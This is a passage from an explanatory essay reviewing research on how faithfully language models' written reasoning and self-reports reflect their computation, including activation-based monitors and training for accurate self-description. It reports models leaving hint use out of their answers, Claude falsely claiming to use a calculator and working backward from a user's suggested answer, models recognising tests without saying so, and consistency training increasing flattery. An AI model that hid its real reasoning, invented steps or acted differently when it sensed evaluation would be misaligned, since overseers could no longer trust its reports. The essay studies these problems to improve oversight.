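In Young's data, the more accurate models tended to acknowledge hints more often, which is the opposite of what the omission prediction would lead us to expect. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and acknowledgement, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, was about 0.76. However, this compares different models from nine developers, while the Dreyfus brothers were describing one learner who becomes more skilled.

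Many users see only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. By a rough count of keywords, 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Hint tests are also unusual situations, since users rarely tell a model that they have a stolen answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no hints and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifying each answer differently. Models trained to reason did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

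### A square root, a guess and a borrowed answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint changed the reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which counting mentions of the hint can't show. They used the method they had applied to 36 + 59. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. Its written steps used the square root of 64, and the trace showed that the model did compute that root. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model reconsidered but still computed 8 and gave the correct result.

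Claude can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When a problem required that value, Claude wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The trace showed no calculation, so the number was apparently a guess.

The researchers also gave Claude a problem in which it had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new answer.

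With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is 3.8 instead of 4. A reader without a calculator would not notice the error, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. Deleting the line about the cosine might change the answer, so the line could pass a test for idle steps. But the model had fitted that line to an answer it already had, much as Dreyfus's executive weights the considerations to support a decision already made.

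Lindsey and colleagues picked these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the examples don't show how often a model reasons backwards. Their trace may have missed some computation behind the guess, and it doesn't explain why Claude used the user's answer.

### Hiding and swapping steps in Olmo-3

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' reasoning short and inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach correct answers after such changes. According to Young, the effect varied a good deal between tasks. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the altered step or recovered the original from the surrounding text.

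Addition makes this easier to investigate because every correct intermediate step is known. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers published copies from three stages of training: after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

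Dalton first trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether a column received a carry. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% of the time in the fine-tuned copy and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, they did little or no better than that guess. The activations therefore contained information about carries, but the signal was far from clear.

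The next step was to change the carry and see whether the answer changed accordingly. In 2145 + 3328, the ones add up to 13, so the tens digit is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the total is 5473. If an intervention removed only that carry, the model should answer 5463. Dalton tested pairs of problems in which a different carry should change one digit in this way and leave the others unchanged.

Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier associated with a carry had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. A second method exchanged a learned part of the activations between two problems. This produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs for the fine-tuned copy and 8 of 64 for the final copy. Directly replacing the activations for the eight tokens before the relevant column produced the predicted answer in none of another 64 pairs.

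Olmo-3 may still carry when it adds, despite these failures. It may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, where none of the three methods would isolate it. The classifiers may also have detected something that merely accompanies a carry, such as large digits in the column to the right.

The written carries gave clearer results. Dalton had each copy continue lines of reasoning that the final copy had begun, with chosen passages hidden as it wrote. Hiding only the passage that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the relevant digit about as often as hiding a random passage. Dalton then hid both that passage and the one that had first established the carry.

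| Copy of Olmo-3 | Correct with nothing hidden | Correct with two random passages hidden | Correct with both carry passages hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| After preference training | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

An investigator who hid one passage at a time would have concluded that the model didn't use the written carry, although the model could find the same information one line earlier. The table doesn't prove that the carry's value was what mattered, because hiding both passages also altered other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing. The damage to the digit that depended on the carry reliably exceeded the random control only in the final copy. These results come from 51 problems.

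Dalton also swapped reasoning between the copies. Every copy was more accurate with the final copy's reasoning than with reasoning from the earlier ones. In a separate experiment with 100 sums of two or four digits, the fine-tuned copy got 89% right with its own reasoning and 96% with the final copy's. The final copy got 91% with the fine-tuned copy's reasoning and 95% with its own. Since both copies scored similarly with the same reasoning, reinforcement learning seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use it.

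The two copies scored 99% and 98% on those 100 sums when they answered immediately, so this result isn't evidence that written reasoning is better than none. In a wider test that included six-digit sums, reasoning raised the final copy's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. That test counted only problems the model finished both with and without reasoning, which excluded about half of the six-digit ones. The fine-tuned copy gained less, but the difference could be due to chance.

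The most direct evidence that written reasoning affects the answer came from ten sums that both copies answered correctly without any reasoning. For each sum, the fine-tuned copy had also written reasoning that led to a wrong total. When given this reasoning, the fine-tuned copy gave the same wrong total on all ten sums, and the final copy did so on seven.

Dalton leaves open the possibility that the copies took the digits from the text without redoing any arithmetic. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tested a similar worry by giving models terse and wordy versions of the same reasoning. In 29 of 32 comparisons, the wordy versions had a larger advantage where the answer was missing, the opposite of what we would expect if they helped only because they were more likely to contain it. Real reasoning of about 119 words also raised six models' accuracy by 2 to 25 percentage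 points more than filler text of about the same length, which hardly helped any of them. Copying therefore doesn't explain the whole benefit of written steps, at least in those models.

### Tasks on which thinking does harm

Written reasoning can also be used to test the interference prediction, that attending to rules or stating them makes skilled performance worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberation harms people's performance. It compared models answering directly with models that reasoned in writing first, and found that written reasoning clearly harmed performance on three of the tasks.

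In one test, models saw 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same grammar. People can often do this without being able to explain how. Guessing would score 50%. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's showed no reliable change. The largest reported fall, of 36 points, is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing two different models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons.

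Models also got worse at matching photographs of a face, as people do after describing one. All six models scored lower, though one model's drop could be due to chance. The effect in people is now less certain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that when 31 laboratories repeated the original experiments, describing a face straight after seeing it on video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 originally. The effect came close to its original size when the laboratories kept the original timing.

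The third task looks most like the Dreyfus account. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles by guessing and receiving feedback, in up to 15 rounds through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned every label in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct labels, the score a person would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions.

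Reasoning stopped hurting the models' performance when Liu and colleagues firmly told them to match the licence plates. The models had been using the wrong rule, and a better one fixed the problem. This doesn't fit the Dreyfus brothers' view that thinking about any rule pulls an expert back to a lower stage. A model also doesn't become an expert in an invented grammar after 15 examples. As with the golfers in Paris, the harm appeared in learners, where the brothers' view predicts little of it.

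The human pattern mostly did not appear on the other three tasks. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, though Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse. Reasoning made no reliable difference when models judged how far a glass of water could tilt. It usually helped them choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Liu and colleagues suggest that people deliberate badly about apartments because they forget the features, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt.

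All these models date from 2024. Work on newer reasoning models has used different tasks, including one that comes close to the textbook prediction. Most listeners conclude from "Some boys play" that not all of them do, but in logic "some" is compatible with "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how much a model thought before interpreting such sentences. Thinking made GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. The share of "not all" readings of "some" fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by 21 in GPT-5.

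When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 128 tokens, the model chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than it did with no thinking. The rate fell below the no-thinking level only when the model reasoned for more than 512 tokens. This resembles an expert who understands a case at once and then goes back to a rule learned in class.

The resemblance is limited because the literal reading of "some" is not a mistake. DeepSeek-V4, however, read the word less literally when it thought. Thinking also improved several models' understanding of remarks that depend on context, such as the reply "I wore gloves" to a question about leaving fingerprints. *BrainBench* (2026) likewise found that thinking helped models get past a literal reading of social situations but sometimes led them away from a correct first answer on physics questions.

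On other problems, thinking rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with and without thinking on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking corrected 38 of GPT-5's answers and made 3 wrong. It corrected 33 of Claude Opus 4's answers and made 7 wrong, with almost all of the improvement in logical reasoning and none in reading comprehension. The prediction may therefore hold for tasks where recognising a pattern works better than any rule the model is likely to state, but it is false as a general claim about skilled performance.

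*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with mistakes on questions about what other people believe. This correlation is not enough to show that the reasoning caused the mistakes, because a confusing question could cause both. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which is better evidence that some of the extra thinking did harm.

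### Easy, hard and unfamiliar questions

On the Dreyfus account, experts answer familiar cases by recognition and reason step by step about unfamiliar ones. If the same holds for models, written steps should contribute more to the answer on questions that a model can't answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, with harder GPQA questions that need several steps.

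Researchers tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B during reasoning with three methods. They used a classifier to predict the final answer from the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another model read the reasoning so far and identify the answer, if any, that the text had reached. If the first two methods find the answer long before the third, the model is writing as though it were undecided. If all three improve together, the model is probably working out the answer as it writes.

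Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the classifier's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227. On one MMLU question, about the term "New World Order", the classifier was over 90% confident from the start. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

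On a question about Python, by contrast, the classifier at first favoured the answer for an older version of the language. Its prediction changed at about the point where the written reasoning mentioned the difference between versions. Such changes of mind in the text were less than half as common per step when the classifier was confident throughout. They seem to reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found that neither the text nor the activations consistently changed first.

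Model size had a similar effect. On the same MMLU questions, the classifier could identify the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, while the smallest version seemed to need its written steps. Stopping the largest version once the classifier was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that some models' reasoning shrank during training without any loss of accuracy.

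The result partly supports the unfamiliar-case prediction, but a hard question is not necessarily an unfamiliar one. A model may have seen thousands of physics problems that still take it several steps. Tsilivis and colleagues' internalised networks answered unusual sums directly and often got them wrong. Difficulty also doesn't guarantee that the written steps match what the model computed, as Claude's cosine example shows. Written steps seem most likely to contribute to the answer when a model can't solve a problem at once but can solve it in stages. If it can't solve the problem even in stages, it may invent them.

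Reasoning steps that affect a model's answer can also make it wrong. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how far the accuracy of six open models fell after peaking during their reasoning. The average loss was 17 percentage points on GPQA and under 2 on a set of mathematics problems. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the peak of any fluctuating measurement is partly due to chance.

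Dalton disputes the inference that written steps have no effect if a model can answer before completing them. Olmo-3 could usually add correctly before it wrote anything, but when Dalton interrupted its reasoning two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer, it was right only about a fifth of the time. The unfinished working may simply have led it to give a partial result. The ten sums with faulty reasoning provide stronger evidence. Asking for an answer before the first step would have produced the correct total every time, yet the steps changed the model's answer in at least seven.

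## Training models to describe themselves accurately

Plunkett and colleagues made GPT-4o's reports of its preferences more accurate by training it on correct ones. They knew which reports were correct because they had chosen the preferences themselves. For ordinary behaviour, a researcher has to work out the correct reports by observing the model, and later training may change the behaviour and leave those reports out of date. The cricket batters' belief about watching the ball had gone out of date in this way. A developer who keeps retraining a model would want its reports to stay accurate without anyone rewriting them.

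### Two ways to remove a contradiction

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train directly for agreement between a model's responses, including agreement between what it says about itself and what it does. For a pair of responses, the objective adds a consistency score $\phi$ to the ordinary one:

$$\max_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]\Big]$$

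Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how good each response is on its own, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The score $\phi$ is 0 if the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent, and −1 if they conflict. Suppose a model says it would refuse to explain how to pick a lock, then explains it when a user asks. The pair scores −1, although each response might have looked fine alone.

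Training can remove this conflict by changing either response. The model can learn to say that it would help, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or it can learn to refuse, which they call self-alignment. Either change produces the same score. If a bank's model claims to ignore postcodes but doesn't, the bank would probably want to change the behaviour, but a researcher who wants to find out what a model does has to change the report while keeping the behaviour fixed.

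A model that refused every request and predicted its refusals would be perfectly consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues accept that training for consistency alone could produce such a model, and recommend combining it with training for helpfulness or a penalty for drifting from the original model. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users. It is an open question whether consistency makes a model less capable on tasks where the right answer depends on context.

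Somebody still has to specify what counts as consistent, so this may only move the difficulty. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing the right response. That is true of the lock, where running the model twice is enough to check, but less so of "I carried the one", because no second answer from the model would contradict it.

### Explaining an earlier version of oneself

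In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question that researchers can check by running the model twice. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B saw a multiple-choice question from MMLU with an added hint, such as "Hint: A", and had to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. To find the correct explanations, the researchers ran the original model with and without each hint. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B.

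The training then made the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\big]}_{\text{explanations}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

$M_0$ is the original model and $M$ is the model in training. In the explanation term, $q$ is a question about the hint and $e$ is the correct explanation of what $M_0$ did. The term is small when $M$ gives that explanation a high probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 at a probability of 90% and 2.30 at 10%.

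The behaviour term concerns ordinary questions $x$ and answers $y$. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and is zero if they haven't moved. If the old model $M_0$ chose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the new model $M$ chooses each half the time, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

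This objective never rewards the model for describing its current behaviour where that differs from the original's. The explanation term penalises it for doing so, because all the explanations describe $M_0$ and stay fixed throughout training. A model that learned these explanations perfectly would still describe $M_0$'s behaviour after its own had changed.

The behaviour still drifted somewhat. On about a fifth of held-out questions, the trained model gave a different answer from the original with the hint, without it, or in both cases. For instance, the original might switch from A to B when given the hint, while the trained model answers B either way. The explanation learned from the original, "my answer would change to B", would then be wrong, because the trained model's answer would not change.

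Where the two explanations differed, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they also found it in two other tasks. In one, a model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and explained how an instruction about framing the story affected its verdict. Its explanations fitted its current behaviour in 82% of the cases where the two explanations differed. In the other, a model explained whether a stated role, such as the user being a sex-education teacher, affected its decision to refuse a request, and the figure was 63%. The refusal task is harder because the model has to predict what a whole reply will be like rather than a single letter.

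Across all the questions with hints, the trained model correctly explained its own behavior about 88% of the time and the original model's behavior 78.5% of the time. Before training, with only a few examples in the prompt, it scored between 14% and 18% on the three tasks. The ability therefore came from training, even though the model was trained to explain a slightly different model.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe by training another copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the new model's behaviour and explanations. This copy described the new model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the new model described itself correctly 88% of the time. The test comes close to the one Song and colleagues asked for, because the copy started from the same weights and learned to behave like the model it was describing. It is better evidence of privileged access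 than comparing GPT-4o with Llama.

### When the reports stop keeping up

With $\lambda$ set to zero, nothing in the training kept the model's behaviour close to the original's, and the result reversed. The trained model's explanations then fitted the original model better than they fitted the trained model itself. Its behaviour also drifted much further, with the share of questions on which both answers still matched the original's falling to about 54% during training, compared with 86% when the behaviour term was included. A $\lambda$ of only about 0.005 was enough to prevent the reversal.

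Guo and colleagues suspected that the explanations have to be mostly true of the current model throughout training. A plausible reason is that predicting a label from one's own behaviour works well only if most labels describe that behaviour. They tested this by rewriting the explanations at every step so that a chosen share was true of the current model and the rest were false. When at least 70% were true, the model described its current behaviour well. At 60% or below, its explanations fitted neither its own behaviour nor the original model's. The behaviour had drifted about equally far from the original in every case, so closeness to the original does not explain the difference.

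The threshold of 0.7 is probably not a general constant. The researchers found it by changing the weights in steps five times as large as usual, because at their usual step size the false explanations did too little damage to show any threshold. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which were true of the original Qwen in only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted Qwen's own behaviour better than Llama's. Wrong labels may do less harm when they describe another model than when their errors are random.

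Two other results don't fit the suspected cause. Larger training steps made the model drift further from the behaviour its explanations described, which should have weakened the coupling, but its advantage in describing itself grew. When the researchers trained only a small addition to the weights, the behaviour still drifted but the advantage disappeared. Guo and colleagues call their account of the conditions incomplete. The effect is more secure than the explanation for it, since it also appeared in four other models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights.

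### Evidence from the activations

One explanation for the coupling is that the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answer when it describes that answer. Guo and colleagues looked for this by intervention. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question into the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation:

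$$\text{effect}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Each $\ell$ is the score the model gives to an output. The source score is from the question that supplied the activations, the target score is from the question that received them, before the copy, and the patched score is from that same receiving question after the copy. An effect of 0 means the copy did nothing, and 1 means it completely reproduced the output for the source question.

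Copying changed the answer and the explanation in largely the same places. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the behaviour term and 0.20 in the original model.

Some correlation is likely even if separate computations produce the answer and the explanation. A prompt that asks about the hint contains the whole original question, so activations that carry the question's content could affect both. But the model trained without the behaviour term read the same prompts and had also learned to give explanations, so shared content is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.53 and 0.89.

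The researchers also repeated the analysis using the answer the model would give without the hint, because the explanation has to name that answer. The effects were smaller, and they were correlated only when the researchers took activations from a question whose answer the hint would change and copied them into one whose answer it wouldn't change. Nobody has explained this asymmetry. The evidence supports some overlap between answering and explaining, but it doesn't identify the steps they share.

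### Behaviour learned from other training

In practice, a developer would train a model on explanations and other material at the same time. Guo and colleagues simulated this with invented questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained the model to answer these questions, but gave it explanations only for ordinary MMLU questions.

The model was right 90.5% of the time when asked how a hint affected its answers to the invented questions. A second model, trained on the same explanations but not on the invented questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour, so general habits of explanation don't account for the result. However, the first model may have needed only to recall the answer it had learned for each question.

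On invented questions that were not in the training data, the score was 79.8%. Guo and colleagues caution that these questions have no right answers, so the model chose almost at random without a hint and followed the hint when there was one. The hint named one of four options at random, so it matched the model's own choice about a quarter of the time. A model that always said "my answer would change" would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time.

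Full marks also required the model to name the answer it would have given without the hint. The original model, shown a few examples, did this 23.8% of the time and often repeated the hint instead. The 79.8% result is some evidence that a model can learn to predict its own arbitrary guesses. It is poor evidence that the model can tell whether a hint has influenced it, because the hint nearly always influenced its answers to these questions.

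Guo and colleagues then used more realistic material. They combined the training on hints with real chat logs or with warm, sympathetic replies, which tend to make models more flattering, and the training on refusals with ordinary web text or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four cases the model's behaviour shifted, and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than they fitted the original behaviour they had come from. They also fitted the new behaviour better than did the explanations of a model that hadn't seen the extra material. A developer could therefore use such reports to notice side effects of training. General ability fell only slightly in the model trained on chat logs, but the one trained on web text lost about five percentage points on school mathematics and nearly seven on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

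The models' behaviour changed while the explanations they had learned stayed the same. When the two disagreed, the models' reports usually matched the behaviour. These results go against the textbook prediction that an expert, as the Dreyfus brothers described one, would keep repeating what the teacher said.

The reports, though, describe what the model would have answered without one cue, not the procedure it used. "Without the hint I would have answered B" doesn't explain how the model arrives at B or how the hint changed its answer. A model could correctly report that it would answer 88 if the 59 in 36 + 59 were 52, and still wrongly claim that it carried a one in the original sum.

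Each model also learned about only one kind of cue, and the question pointed to that cue, so an auditor would already have to suspect the hint to ask about it. The refusal model never learned to report that a stated role would turn a helpful reply into a refusal, because this hardly ever happened in its training data. A method that needs many examples of a behaviour will tend to miss rare behaviours, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to know about.

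### Putting the admission into the reasoning

If a model mentioned a cue unprompted, an auditor would not have to guess which cue to ask about. Hase and Potts (2026) tried to achieve this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by training the model's written reasoning. The model gets a question containing a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and writes its reasoning before answering. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the answer and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The researchers count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is correct.

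If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Rewriting was five times as efficient as waiting for the model to produce faithful reasoning by chance and rewarding it.

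Hase and Potts don't measure success on cues by ordinary accuracy. The cues they kept for testing changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, to MMLU questions only 16% of the time. A monitor that always said "the cue had no influence" would be right in the other 84% of cases and would catch nothing. They use instead

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. The lazy monitor scores zero. One that caught 20% of influenced answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would score √(0.20 × 0.95), or 44%. Because false alarms lower the score, a model can't do well by blaming the professor every time.

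Training raised gpt-oss-120b's faithfulness score by about 35 points. It worked better than asking the model to reason more or telling it exactly how the test would work. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

The improvement was much smaller, only about 2 percentage points in the simulator's accuracy, when the altered question was a related one rather than the same question without its cue. Another model wrote the related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. This test was hard because Hase and Potts had deliberately kept questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer. But it also comes closer than the other test to measuring behavioural faithfulness as a whole.

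The gains did not extend to cues against an answer. A model might learn to admit that a professor's support for B swayed it, yet omit that a professor's doubts about B also swayed it. This suggests that the training taught models to acknowledge one kind of suggestion rather than to report whatever had influenced them.

The training also does not aim to reduce the influence itself. Hase and Potts want the model only to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, which in the terms used by Pres and colleagues is self-description without self-alignment. A trained model may therefore defer to the professor as much as before.

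### Teaching a model to describe its own features

Reports about hints and related questions concern behaviour, but those in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also concern activations. The researchers trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what sort of text activates a given internal feature, how replacing an activation would change the output, and how removing part of the input would change it.

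For the questions about features, the researchers inserted a feature into the model where a word's representation would normally go and trained the model to describe it, for example as "city names". The reference descriptions came from an automated procedure that searches for the text that best predicts when the feature is active. The next table gives scores out of 100 for describing Llama-3.1-8B. For new features, another model judged how closely each description matched the reference. For complete activations, which no model had trained on, the score is the correlation between the activity the description predicts and the real activity.

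| Source of the descriptions | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B described them, and its own complete activations far better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Llama-3.1-8B also needed less than 1% of the training data to match the method that reuses the description of the most similar feature.

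But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, described Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B described itself. Song and colleagues' objection applies here, because the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which a model shares with its close relatives. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 on new features until the researchers prepared a better conversion from the smaller model's activations to its own. Some of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore come from compatibility between the activations of the model giving the description and those of the model being described.

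The target model also stayed fixed while a copy learned to describe the original. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the copy describes the weights it had before the training. Guo and colleagues later showed that a model trained on such explanations can come to describe itself as it is after the training, but only for the effects of cues.

A description of what activates a feature also falls short of a procedural report. A model might correctly describe the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" without saying how that pattern contributes to the answer. The questions about replaced activations come closer. If Claude could reliably predict whether swapping that pattern for one without a carry would change 95 to 93 or to 83, it would be making a claim about its own method that researchers could check.

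### Reading activations with a trained translator

Anthropic has also tried a method that doesn't involve asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to the original $h$, and the researchers report the result as

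$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models the figure was about 0.6 to 0.8, at a single layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the network.

The method needs no human labels, because the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. It also doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. A model trained to hide an aim might deny it when asked, but training rewards the verbaliser for conveying whatever the activation contains.

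Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translator before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The translator described Claude recognising that it was being tested in cases where Claude's own text never mentioned a test. Early versions of the model also treated some English-speaking users as Russian, and the translator's descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

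In another test, when Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description included an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

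The reward depends only on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a reward can't certify an explanation. In their hypothetical example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry", in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing with little effect on the reward.

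Suppose the translator described Claude's activations during 36 + 59 as "a total near 92, with a one carried from the units". The words "a total near 92" might be enough to rebuild the activations. The whole description would then score well, including the clause about carrying, even though tracing Claude's computation revealed no carry.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm than removing false ones, but removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, not to whether it is true. None of the claims concerned what the model was doing with the text. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training,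 though it should have fallen if training had rewarded truth.

The criticism is convincing about the score. It weakens the case studies less because, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported each one with another method. They also advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses and looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims.

Independent checks are hardest to find for the behaviour that matters most. Changing prompts to look more or less like tests changed how often the descriptions mentioned testing, so something in Claude's activations distinguishes tests from real use. It might be a belief that a test is under way or a record that the prompt sounds artificial, since the experiments would have produced the same results in either case.

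Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the doubtful clause and comparing the two reconstructions. If they are identical, the score does not support the clause. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations, as with the rabbit and the mouse, and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. But the critics point out that adding such a difference may work much like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, a positive result would show that the state affects behaviour, but not that the clause describes the state correctly.

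### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team nonetheless wants to do more monitoring by reading activations, because it fears that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods like Hase and Potts's can improve only the reasoning a model writes down.

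The team used to concentrate on accounting fully for a network's mechanisms. It now prioritizes research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that translates activations into descriptions could be useful even if the descriptions were sometimes wrong about why a model acted, as long as it flagged the right conversations for someone to examine. But an auditor who wants to know which rule the model followed can't tolerate those errors.

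## Where the comparison with human experts fails

### Skills that nobody taught

On the first page of their 1980 report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus say people can acquire a skill as a baby would, by imitation and trial and error, or learn it from an instructor or a manual. They thought instruction far more efficient, and essential for dangerous skills such as flying. Their stages cover only people who learn through instruction.

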